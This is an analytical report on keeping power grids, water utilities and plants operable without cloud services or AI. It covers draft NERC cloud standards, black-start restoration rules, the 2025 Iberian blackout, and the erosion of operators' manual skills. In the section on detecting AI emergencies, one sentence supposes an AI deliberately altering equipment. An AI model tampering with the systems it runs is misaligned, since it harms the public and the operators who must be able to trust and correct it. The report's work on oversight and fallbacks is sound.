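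The two sets of standards would exist side by side. A utility could keep its main control system under the old standards and put a cloud database of past readings under the new 100-series. Under the options Folkerth describes, any system with a cloud component would have to use the 100-series. The new standards would set objectives, such as controlling who has access, and the utility would choose how to meet them.

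In July 2026 NERC posted four drafts for informal comment, covering which systems count, governance, system protection and purchasing. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a guide from a training company, quotes the drafts' central new definition, which keeps the old 15-minute test for harm to the grid but applies it to "cyber services or systems" instead of devices. An AI in the cloud that met the test would be covered, regardless of who owned the machines.

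Alrich objects in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* that the drafts don't define "cyber service" or "cyber system". Modern software contains hundreds of components, and an auditor might count each one as a service while the utility counts only the whole. The same dispute could arise over AI if a vendor's alarm tool sends queries to a language model run by a second company. The utility might list only the tool and never examine the model.

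Each utility's "system security plan" would explain how the utility meets each objective and which tasks its provider performs. A senior manager or a delegate would approve the plan at least every 15 months. But NERC and FERC have no authority over cloud providers, so the utility would remain answerable for tasks it can't perform or inspect. Morgan Lewis therefore expects compliance to depend heavily on what the contract requires the provider to do and disclose.

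Alrich writes in Energy Central's *Is the cloud safe for the Bulk Electric System?* that most cloud providers don't negotiate terms, answer individual questionnaires or let customers audit them. They offer general security certificates instead, which don't address most of the risks specific to the cloud.

None of the new standards is in force, and on 25 November 2026 Faulhefer still described the series as proposed. According to Alrich, the team had planned to hold a first ballot in September but postponed it until early 2027 at the earliest. Morgan Lewis says the goal is to finish the project by the end of 2027. Alrich doubts that utilities will have to comply before 2030.

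### Would the drafts require a utility to work without the cloud?

So far, there is no sign that the four drafts would impose a duty to keep operating when a cloud service is lost. HSI's guide to them mentions none. The new definition treats unavailability as a possible harm, but only to decide which services the rules cover. A utility could therefore correctly identify its cloud command service as critical, protect it well and still have no other way to open a breaker.

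A duty could still appear in the later standards. One would cover recovery and another, CIP-116, would cover risks specific to the cloud. But recovery usually means restoring the service, which does little to help operators while it is down. The project's charter requires the team to consider resilience and restarting the grid after a blackout. Alrich attended several of the team's meetings in 2025 and never heard it discuss these or any of the other ten risks on the charter's list.

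NERC's separate rule on backup control centres would still apply, but the main and backup centres could use the same cloud. The simplest fix would be a sentence in CIP-116 requiring utilities to show they can open breakers and read essential measurements with every cloud service disconnected. Some commenters on the team's plans asked for field trials before final approval. Disconnecting the cloud for a day would be a good trial, and NERC could use the results to estimate what such a rule might cost.

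### The utilities' case for the cloud

Utilities have good reasons to want cloud services, the best of which is security. Around 2017, an auditor told Alrich he had made a large utility give up a cloud monitoring service it had used for years. The replacement ran on the utility's own computers and couldn't use threat reports from around the world as they came in. The auditor said it "broke his heart" because he knew the control centres would be less well protected.

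The problem may soon affect more utilities. From October 2028, they must monitor traffic inside their control centres' networks for intruders, and many of the services that do this run only in the cloud.

Staying out of the cloud is also getting expensive. One vendor quoted a large utility $80,000 for the cloud version of a product and $800,000 for the version it could run itself. Other vendors still fix bugs in their older versions but release new features only in the cloud. A utility that insists on local software may eventually be running an old, expensive product that few people know how to maintain.

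Alrich also considers cloud software inherently more secure, partly because the vendor can fix a weakness for every customer at once. But a vendor's mistake can also affect all of its customers at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update through its cloud that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which had to be repaired in person.

Cloud services may well be more reliable than a utility's own servers, but a failure affects every utility that uses the service. Suppose a utility's own servers are down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, and a cloud service 0.1%, or about 9 hours. The cloud is better for a single utility. But two neighbours with their own servers would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours), if their failures are unrelated. If they share the cloud service, they are down together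 for all 9 hours and can't help each other during that time.

A cloud failure matters more for electricity than for most industries. Alrich compares a refinery with a grid control centre. If the refinery's cloud fails, the refinery shuts down, and in the worst case an explosion hurts people nearby. A control centre that can't monitor its grid may fail to prevent a blackout that spreads across several states, as happened in 2003. A utility that considers only its own losses will therefore accept more risk than its neighbours would like, which is a good argument for a binding rule.

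A utility can get most of these benefits while keeping control of its commands. Security services and forecasting models mainly need to receive data, which they can do over a one-way link. The danger comes from sending commands and logins through the cloud, which also brings smaller gains. It seems reasonable to let utilities freely use cloud services that receive data, but to allow commands and logins through the cloud only where a local path also exists and staff have tested it.

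### What a contract should keep

CISA already advises owners to control when a vendor's AI features are on. This matters because, as Ampyx Cyber points out, software that a utility vetted long ago can gain AI features later, and the utility's change process may not catch them. Five contract terms could preserve the local path.

| Term | What the vendor would agree to | How the utility can check |
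|---|---|---|
| Local operation | The equipment runs and takes commands on site without a link, and no licence or location check can stop it | Unplug the link for three days |
| Customer-controlled AI | AI features arrive switched off, and only the utility can turn them on | Work a full shift with them off |
| Notice of model changes | The utility gets 30 days' notice and can keep the old version for a time | Run past emergencies through the new version |
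| Local credentials | Each site has a login that the utility controls and no outside server has to approve | Log in at a substation with the link down |
| Tested disconnection | The vendor lists everything the product connects to and helps with a yearly test | Cut every listed connection and look for failures |

Some of these terms have drawbacks. A local login is another credential that an attacker could steal, so it should require a physical token that works offline, and the utility should record every use. Thirty days is too long to wait for an urgent security fix, so the contract could let the vendor send such fixes immediately as long as they don't change the model.

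A voluntary guide that the US Department of Energy published on 1 December 2026 could help with the negotiations. According to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, it contains 56 lists of security controls for cloud providers, which a utility could give to a vendor. It also covers who holds the credentials for each connection, and providers that depend on companies the utility can't see. Deciding not to use the cloud at all is an acceptable outcome under the guide.

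A single utility has little chance of changing Amazon's terms, but it may not need to. The company that sells the control software or the inverter is usually smaller and may negotiate to win the sale. Several utilities could also agree on the same five terms and buy together.

Some of the five terms depend more than others on the vendor keeping its word. A vendor can break a promise to give notice of model changes, and the utility may find out only after something has gone wrong. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the promise is useless. A login stored on site and a controller that runs without an outside connection will keep working in either case. A utility that can't get all five terms should therefore insist on those two and test them before it pays.

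## Could grid black-start rules serve as a model for restoring services without AI?

Local logins and controllers keep a utility's equipment usable without its vendor, but staff still need a plan for using them. Grid operators have to keep such a plan for black starts, when they restart a dead grid without outside power. The rules require them to choose the equipment in advance, train the people and test both on a schedule. Most of this would work for a water company that has lost its AI, but it would also need a way to recognise that the emergency had begun.

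### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls must be running before generation begins. A black start therefore begins with a generator that can start without power from the grid. This is often a hydroelectric plant, which needs only a battery or a small diesel engine to open its water gates and power its controls.

Operators then energise a line from this generator to the next power station. The main difficulty is high voltage. A long line with almost no load behaves like a capacitor and supplies reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields instead of doing useful work. A 100-kilometre line at 400 kilovolts supplies roughly 60 megavars of reactive power, which may be more than a small generator can absorb. Operators can use a shorter line or a lower voltage, or connect a reactor, a large coil that absorbs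 reactive power.

At the next station, the problem is low voltage. A big pump motor can draw five or more times its normal current as it starts, which makes the voltage dip. If it dips too far, the motor stalls or relays disconnect the line, and the operators have to start again.

Once the second station is running, operators connect some customers because the generators need load to run steadily. They do this in small blocks because each added load makes the frequency fall. In the islanding example, a 20-megawatt shortfall made the frequency fall by 1.5 hertz a second, so connecting a 5-megawatt neighbourhood to the same generators would make it fall by 0.375 hertz a second. Connecting that neighbourhood to a similar grid of 10,000 megawatts would make the frequency fall a hundred times more slowly.

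The neighbourhood may also draw much more than 5 megawatts at first, because after hours without power its refrigerators and heaters all switch on together. Engineers call this cold load pickup, and *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) includes it in its restoration model. If demand briefly doubles, the frequency falls by 0.75 hertz a second. Unless the generators respond, relays start disconnecting customers after two-thirds of a second.

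Operators usually build several islands like this at once, then join them with the same careful matching that an island needs before it rejoins the wider grid. Each connection steadies the frequency because more machines share the effect of the next block of load, but a badly timed connection can black out both islands.

### What the black-start rules require

Under NERC's standard EOP-005, each transmission operator writes a restoration plan, and a regional reliability coordinator approves it. WECC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* contains the version that has applied in British Columbia since October 2020. The plan must list every black-start generator with its location, capacity and type, and the route from each one to the next station. It must also cover outside power for nuclear plants. The plan applies until operators can choose which customers to reconnect next without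 having to base the choice on frequency or voltage.

The European Union's (2017) code on grid emergencies and restoration requires plans for two restart strategies. In a top-down restart, power comes from a neighbouring grid, which must help unless this would endanger its own supply. In a bottom-up restart, operators use their own generators.

| | NERC | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Test of each black-start generator | At least once every three calendar years | At least every three years |
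| Training | Yearly for control room operators; two hours every two calendar years for black-start plant staff and for field crews with special tasks | Under a separate regulation |
| Joint drills | Two a year in each coordinator's area, with each operator invited at least once every two calendar years | Under a separate regulation |
| Voice communications | A separate standard requires an alternative system and a monthly test | 24 hours of backup power; yearly test of the system, and a test of its backup power every five years |
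| Backup control room | Working within two hours; yearly test | Working within three hours; yearly test |

The figures for NERC's joint drills come from its companion standard EOP-006, in WECC's *System Restoration Coordination*. The EU code also requires phone systems that identify calls from the grid operator, so that the other party can answer immediately. Such caller identification would be just as useful for an order to disconnect a data centre.

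The generator test is a form of demonstrated operation, because staff must start the machine without help from the grid. But under NERC's rule, if they can't energise a busbar (the conductor that connects a station's circuits) during the test, the owner can instead confirm that the generator is able to. The test doesn't have to include the line, the next power station or any customers. Operators must check every five years that the whole plan works, but they can do so by simulation. That is understandable, because a live test would mean blacking out a region, but requiring only two hours of training every two years is harder to defend.

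Neither set of rules keeps AI out of restoration. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* describes reinforcement learning as one way to find the best order of steps. Engineers could prepare a plan with it, then check and print the plan. If operators depended on the model during the restart, they would need a backup plan in case it became unavailable.

### How Spain and Portugal got their power back

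At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. EU law required the investigation.

Spain began with a top-down restart. Operators re-energised a line from France at 12:44 and the link to Morocco at 13:04, according to the trade publication PAC World. They also used black-start plants inside Spain, where eight electrical islands were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest.

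Portugal's only neighbour is Spain, so it had to restore power bottom-up. At 12:35 and 12:43, its grid operator asked two plants to start, a hydroelectric plant at Castelo do Bode and a gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro. Both failed at first, then succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26 (ENTSO-E, 2025), so Portugal waited more than three and a half hours for its first island. A line from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up the restoration. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at around 04:00. By 07:00, Spain had restored 99.95% of demand, according to its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

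The recovery was quick for such a large blackout and is good evidence that black-start planning works. It is also evidence that a plant on the list may not start when operators need it. EU law already required a test every three years. According to Digital Substation, the investigators also want one after any significant change to a plant's voltage regulator or protection. That seems right, because a test provides little information about equipment altered since.

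heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that there were also communication problems involving several local grid operators and large users. Spain's transmission grid was back in less than 16 hours, well within the 24 hours of backup power that the EU code requires for the phones of everyone with a role in the plan. So either some of this equipment didn't work properly, or the problems had another cause, for example procedures or companies that had no role in the plan.

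The blackout also shows the danger of relying on manual control for everything. Spain's operators connected reactors by hand to hold the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. People can restart a grid over several hours, but a collapse that takes about a minute is too fast for them to stop. Conventional automation can stop it without AI.

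### A restoration plan for a water utility

An equivalent plan for restoring services without AI would list the functions to restore, the order in which to restore them, and an AI-free tool for each. It would also name the people responsible, set test dates, and define what counts as passing a test. The water utility in this example is invented, and all the numbers are illustrative.

The utility supplies 200,000 people with 50,000 cubic metres of water a day. AI schedules its pumps, sets the chlorine dose, ranks alarms and looks for leaks. One morning, staff find that the AI has been setting the wrong dose, and they stop the treatment works. The utility's tanks hold 15,000 cubic metres of safe water. At the normal rate of about 2,080 cubic metres an hour, this will last just over seven hours. The plan therefore gives staff six hours to restore treatment and pumping, which leaves about 2,500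 cubic metres for fires and mistakes.

| Order | Function | Tool without AI | People per shift | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact every site | Radios with 24 hours of backup power, and a printed call list | 1 controller | 15 minutes | Monthly |
| 2 | Disconnect the AI and take readings | Selector switches and gauges at each site, hand-held chlorine tests | 6 in field crews, 1 laboratory technician | 2 hours | Every six months |
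| 3 | Disinfect the water | Dosing pump that an operator sets by hand | 1 treatment operator | 3 hours | Every six months |
| 4 | Supply the hospital's district | Level switches, or pumps that crews run by hand | The same crews | 4 hours | Every six months |
| 5 | Supply the other districts, one at a time | The same | The same crews | 6 hours | Yearly |
| 6 | Find leaks and save energy | None at first | None | After the emergency | None |

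The operator needs only a flow meter and a printed chart to set the chlorine dose. At a flow of 2,080 cubic metres an hour and a dose of 2 grams per cubic metre, the pump must add about 4.2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. The technician then tests the water and the operator adjusts the pump.

Water crews reconnect one district at a time for much the same reason that grid operators connect small blocks of load. If water rushes into empty pipes, trapped air and pressure surges can burst them. Crews can leave saving energy until later, just as the EU code lets grid operators suspend electricity trading if it would hinder a restart.

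The plan needs nine people per shift, or 18 for two 12-hour shifts. This assumes that six of the 12 pumping stations have level switches, which start a pump when a tank is low and stop it when the tank is full. Three crews of two can then look after the other six stations. Without the switches, the utility would need six crews, which would bring the total to 30 people. If it can't find that many people with the right skills, it should probably buy the switches.

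Each function should also have a second tool where possible. If each of the first five steps has a 90% chance of working the first time, and failures are independent, all five work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Adding an equally reliable second tool to each step, one that fails independently of the first, raises this to 95% (0.99⁵). Portugal had two black-start plants and both had failed attempts, so a utility shouldn't count on either tool working immediately.

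Once a year, staff would run one district of 20,000 people for 24 hours with the AI off, and rehearse the rest of the plan in a simulator. To pass, they would have to meet every deadline, keep the district's water pressure above 2 bar, and keep every hourly chlorine reading at the tap between 0.2 and 2 milligrams per litre, all without consulting an AI tool. If they failed, they would fix the cause and repeat the test, as the EU code requires for black-start equipment.

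They would also repeat the test whenever the AI was given a new function. A vendor that updates its model monthly would make 36 updates during a three-year test interval. Most wouldn't affect a dosing pump that an operator sets by hand, but one might add a function that has no backup. NERC requires an operator to submit a revised restoration plan before making a planned permanent change to the grid that would affect the plan, and the same rule would suit changes to AI.

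### An emergency that may go unnoticed

The written plan, the real tests and the joint drills transfer to AI with little change, but it is harder to tell when an AI emergency has begun. Under EU rules, a grid is in a blackout if it has lost more than half its demand or has had no voltage for three minutes. A faulty AI may keep giving plausible answers for weeks, and staff may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

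The plan therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the AI. The water utility could start its plan if two hand tests in a row differed from the reported chlorine level by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre. A warning from the vendor or an order from the government could also trigger it. The shift supervisor should be able to start the plan without asking anyone, because a false alarm would usually cost only some overtime and electricity.

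Grid operators also know the state of a dead grid fairly well. They can open its breakers and restore power from a full shutdown. A water utility that switches off its AI may still have pumps running, false readings on its screens and settings that the AI changed last month. Before relying on its computers, it would need printed copies of the correct settings and a clean backup of its software.

Water is at least as predictable as electricity, so staff can check meter readings against the level in the tanks. If the meters show 2,080 cubic metres an hour leaving the tanks and 1,250 entering, the tanks should lose 830 cubic metres an hour. If their total surface area is 4,000 square metres, the level should fall by about 21 centimetres an hour, which staff can check with a measuring tape. A benefits office has no such check on its payment records and would need regular offline copies from before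 the trouble began, so the black-start model suits physical services better than offices.

Knowing the cause also matters more after an AI incident than after a blackout. Operators could restore power after the Iberian blackout without a full explanation, which ENTSO-E took almost 11 months to publish. If an AI has deliberately altered equipment, staff need to know what it reached before they trust that equipment again.

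### Dependence that nobody has listed

A grid operator can list its black-start generators because their number is limited. AI is harder to list, since it may be in the telephone network, the login system or the chlorine supplier's ordering software. Black-start plans can also miss hidden dependencies. A gas-fired generator may be able to start without the grid, but it still needs fuel, and some gas pipelines use electric pumps. RTO Insider's *EOP-005* page describes an official American report on how gas disruptions could affect black-start plans.

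Joint drills are the best way to find these links. The water utility should invite its power company, telephone company and chemical supplier to a drill and ask each to work without AI for a few hours. An AI-free plan that covers only the utility's own building could fail if the supplier can't deliver chlorine without AI.

The utility's plan should also work bottom-up, even if no outside help arrives. Spain could draw power from France because the rest of Europe still had electricity. Water companies that share an AI vendor, like utilities that share a cloud provider, may all lose the service at once and have no crews to lend each other.

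### Who would pay for readiness?

Many grid operators pay power plants to be ready for a black start, and NERC requires the two sides to have written agreements or agreed procedures. No one pays a water utility to be able to run without AI. The utility bears the cost every year, while most of the benefit goes to the public, and only if there is an emergency.

The cost could be fairly small. If 18 people each spend 16 hours a year on training and tests, at an illustrative $60 an hour, the utility pays $17,280 a year, or about 9 cents for each person it serves. Six level switches at $20,000 each would add a one-time cost of $120,000. A larger utility with more complicated equipment would pay more, and one that had already lost its manual controls might pay far more.

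A regulator that sets water prices could let the utility recover these costs, but only after the utility passes the yearly test. If utilities could recover them for a written plan alone, they might not discover that the dosing pump doesn't work until a real emergency.

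## Do manual overrides still work when operators rarely run the system themselves?

A manual override lets a person stop an automatic system or take control from it. Even an override that works perfectly may be of little use if nobody remembers how to run the system. Grid operators practise black starts because they hardly ever do one. Work that AI has taken over can become just as unfamiliar, even if people did it every day a few years ago.

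### Seven things an override needs

Suppose an AI balances the load on a city's grid. It makes a mistake that overloads a line, and the line will disconnect in 20 minutes. An operator has to take over and move some of the load elsewhere.

| What the operator needs | How the override fails without it |
|---|---|
| Notice | The AI's alarm summary omits the overload, so nobody takes over |
| Time | The operator needs 25 minutes to work out what is happening |
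| Information the AI hasn't filtered | The screen shows the AI's estimate of the current, not the meter's reading |
| Authority | The operator has to ask a manager, who doesn't answer the phone |
| Skill | The operator opens the wrong breaker |
| Enough people | One person has to make decisions for 60 substations at once |
| A process that people can control | The AI has been running the grid so close to its limits that nobody can hold it there by hand |

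The override fails if any one of these is missing. If each is in place 95% of the time, and they fail independently, all seven are in place 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Perfect training would raise that to 74%, so a utility should find out which of the seven is weakest before it pays for more courses. The EU AI Act's oversight duty covers competence and authority, but it doesn't set a number of staff or require that people can still control the process by hand.

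### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators the jobs they couldn't work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails.

Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

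Knowledge fades too, and even an operator who retains it needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act without that preparation.

Telling operators to watch more closely doesn't help much. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so operators may face the problem late as well as unprepared.

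Operators may understand this better than their managers. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack the skills gained that way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, whose users may never learn the work they are supposed to check.

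Bainbridge was writing about conventional automation, so the problem doesn't depend on machine learning. As one remedy, Bainbridge proposed that computers make decisions by methods and at a speed that operators can follow. Engineers can often do this for systems that use fixed rules, but rarely for neural networks.

### What happened to pilots' skills

Bainbridge's paper explains why operators' skills can be expected to fade, but not by how much. Some of the best measurements come from airline pilots, who have worked with conventional automation for decades.

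Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although few regularly practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off.

The pilots' thinking skills had declined much more. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away from the runway without a significant error. The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the automatic warnings. With a faulty altimeter, every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude.

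The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so lost practice may not explain some of these errors. *Flying the Needles* (2016) adds better evidence that practice matters, at least for hand control. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

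These results probably apply fairly well to control rooms. A field worker may remember for years how to close a breaker by hand, but an operator who has to work out which breaker to close relies on the kind of skill that was weakest in the simulator.

### Doctors before and after AI

The evidence on AI itself comes mainly from medicine, and it is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had begun to use an AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, but they still did some examinations without it. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

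That is a loss of about a fifth in a very short time. But the patients before and after were different people, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, this was the only study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

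A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, but showed no clear benefit once they stopped.

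The Norwegian study has a somewhat better design because it compared each doctor's work across all three phases. But its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so it doesn't rule out a loss like the one in the Polish study. It remains unclear whether a few months of AI assistance weakens a doctor's eye.

Control room operators could do worse than either study suggests. The doctors still held the instrument and examined every patient themselves, whereas an operator whose AI does the switching may go two years without doing any.

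### The evidence from control rooms

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to control-room work in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, where 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and for the rest it moved the aircraft apart by itself. In both groups, the automation missed six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch.

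Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it had missed, though they fixed about as many. The odds of fixing a missed conflict also fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. This is a good reason not to plan for one person to take over everything the AI was doing.

The experiment measured attention over a few hours, not skill loss over years, and the students were not professional controllers. A 12-second delay also matters little if the operator has 20 minutes to respond.

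Nobody seems to have measured grid operators' skills before and after years of working with AI, perhaps because few operators have worked with it for long. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". One of the first such tools, GridOptions, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines but leaves the choice and the switching to the operators. Utilities therefore still have a chance to test their operators and get a baseline for later comparison, though in five years it may be too late.

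### Why a better AI can leave weaker staff

An organisation can lose these skills without being careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays to keep its staff good at finding errors while an automated checker also looks for them. As the checker improves, extra human skill adds less on an ordinary day, so the organisation spends less on practice.

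In the paper's numerical example, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the best checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. These numbers come from a model, not a real control room, but the mechanism is plausible. It also means a utility's good results with AI are no evidence that the utility could manage without AI.

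In the model, raising the false-alarm rate that staff accept from 5% to 20% increases their detection rate at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no extra training. This suggests that, as an emergency measure, an operator who has just switched off an AI should investigate readings that would normally seem unimportant, if checking them takes little effort.

### Two companies that went back to manual control

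The best-known case of people restoring power by hand followed the 2015 cyberattack that cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian electricity customers and later inspired the American "retro" pilot. Attackers hit three regional electricity companies within 30 minutes, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre. They used the companies' own control software to open breakers. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours. Some areas had no power for up to six hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*.

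The attackers also tried to prevent recovery by ruining devices that carried commands to the substations and flooding one company's call centre with thousands of calls so customers couldn't report outages. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* explains that staff then had to switch from automatic to manual mode and work on site.

The override worked because the attackers hadn't damaged the breakers and the companies had people who could reach and operate them. For a utility planning its own recovery, the number of crews matters at least as much as the malware, but it has received much less attention. If each visit took 75 minutes and the substations had no staff on site, Kyivoblenergo would have needed about 15 crews to restore 30 substations in three hours.

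In March 2019, ransomware hit about 22,000 computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, across 170 sites in 40 countries. Many of its roughly 35,000 employees went back to pen and paper. Some plants switched production lines to manual control, in some cases with help from retired workers who remembered the old methods. Several days later, the division that shapes aluminium into parts was running at only about half its normal output. Production took weeks to recover, and the attack cost the company hundreds of millions of kroner.

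Norsk Hydro's experience shows that a large company can keep operating manually, but its reliance on retired workers, who won't always be available, also supports Bainbridge's warning about later generations of operators. Neither attack involved taking over from an AI, whose faults may go unnoticed for much longer.

### Sixty substations and an eight-hour battery

The staffing problem depends mostly on the number of sites and the time each visit takes. If a utility with 60 substations loses remote control during a blackout, and each visit takes 75 minutes, including the drive, equipment check and switching, then visiting every substation once takes 75 crew-hours.

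Twelve crews making five visits each would finish in 6.25 hours, while six crews making ten visits each would need 12.5 hours. This matters because a substation without outside power runs its relays and breaker controls on a battery. If the batteries last eight hours, six crews can finish only 36 substations before they run out. At the other 24, crews may still be able to move the breakers by hand, but restoring power to a line without working relays is dangerous.

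The utility needs at least ten two-person crews to finish within eight hours. That means at least 20 qualified people who are nearby and awake, and the work may fall at night or on a holiday.

The crews' skill also affects the total time. If they are out of practice and each visit takes 105 minutes, even 12 crews need 8.75 hours and miss the deadline.

A utility with only six crews can start with the substations that supply the hospitals and waterworks. If there are 15 of these, the crews can finish them in 3.75 hours. Larger batteries or portable generators would also help, and may cost less than keeping more crews.

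Training that starts after trouble begins comes too late. Gan and Gan calculate that if skill declines by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum it needs. By the same arithmetic, a utility that needs 10 capable crews would need to start with about 14.

### Proving 72 hours without AI

One proposal, developed with chemical plants in mind, would make operators prove they can run the system for 72 hours without AI while staying within set limits on safety and errors. The number is a bit arbitrary, but it is long enough to include several shift changes and at least two nights. It also requires enough people to cover six 12-hour shifts, so a plant could not rely on its best operator alone, as it could for two hours.

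The plant would decide in advance when to switch to manual control. Triggers could include sensor failures that spoil the AI's data, settings that swing back and forth after the AI changes them, or a process approaching its emergency shutdown limits. An operator's suspicion would also be enough. Staff would then either switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice.

Letting the AI give advice is risky if the problem is bad information, because the operator may go on believing it. Staff should then switch the AI off completely, including any part that ranks alarms. Handing over control only when the process is close to its shutdown limits gives an unprepared operator an unstable process and very little time. It would be better to trigger the handover earlier and let the conventional shutdown system act if the operator can't regain control.

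The operator at the console would have authority to take over without asking an AI team. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stays off. Security staff would investigate but couldn't veto an urgent safety decision.

The plant would also set a deadline for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and measure whether staff meet it. A plant may assume the switch takes a few minutes and find in a drill that it takes two hours. The plant would also record how many errors staff make without AI and what share of staff have taken part in a drill.

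The AI would return only after engineers had found the cause and checked its data and models. At first it would only advise while people kept control, which would let staff compare its decisions with their own and give operators some extra practice.

### Are the drills worth the risk?

Plant managers can reasonably object that an AI-off drill creates the danger it is meant to prepare for, because it puts people who are out of practice in charge of a hazardous process. A mistake could injure someone or black out a town.

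Drills also cost money. As an invented example, suppose a 72-hour drill needs five extra people on each of six 12-hour shifts, at $60 an hour. Labor would cost $21,600, and losing 2% of an output worth $500,000 a day would bring the total to $51,600. A one in 1,000 chance of a $20 million accident would add $20,000 in expected costs, for a total of $71,600. The drill would then pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $10 million loss by about 0.7 percentage points. That seems achievable for a plant that relies heavily on AI, but perhaps not for one that uses it only to plan maintenance.

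Operators can do much of the preparation during normal shifts, without a live drill. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Thirty minutes on each of 180 shifts a year would give an operator 90 hours of practice, at times when the plant is stable and the automation can resume control. CISA likewise notes that involving people in decisions keeps them trained for emergencies.

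Simulators can cover faults that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general problem-solving. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others, possibly because they had practised only a few familiar failures. A plant that repeats the same drill every year could have the same problem.

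Plants can also test one unit at a time, but these partial tests don't show whether the plant has enough people. Three operators may each be able to run any of nine units by hand, but they can't run all nine at once. A plant should therefore rehearse the whole takeover in a simulator, with only the staff who would be on duty, and run the full 72 hours only during a quiet period every few years.

Regulators in other industries already require regular practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rule for reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

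A similar rule for control rooms would have to count only hours with the AI off, because otherwise an operator could qualify by watching the AI for seven shifts. US aviation has had trouble tracking manual practice. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often they did.

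### Jobs that are too fast for people

Operators cannot take over from an AI that makes decisions in a fraction of a second, however much they practice. The only workable fallback for such functions is conventional automation.

| Function | Rough time available | Fallback without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a line after a short circuit | A tenth of a second | Protective relay |
| Cutting off customers when the frequency collapses | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | Relays with fixed frequency limits |
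| Stopping a rapid rise in pressure | Seconds | Conventional trip and relief valve |
| Relieving an overloaded line | Often 10 to 30 minutes | A practised operator, with a relay as backup |
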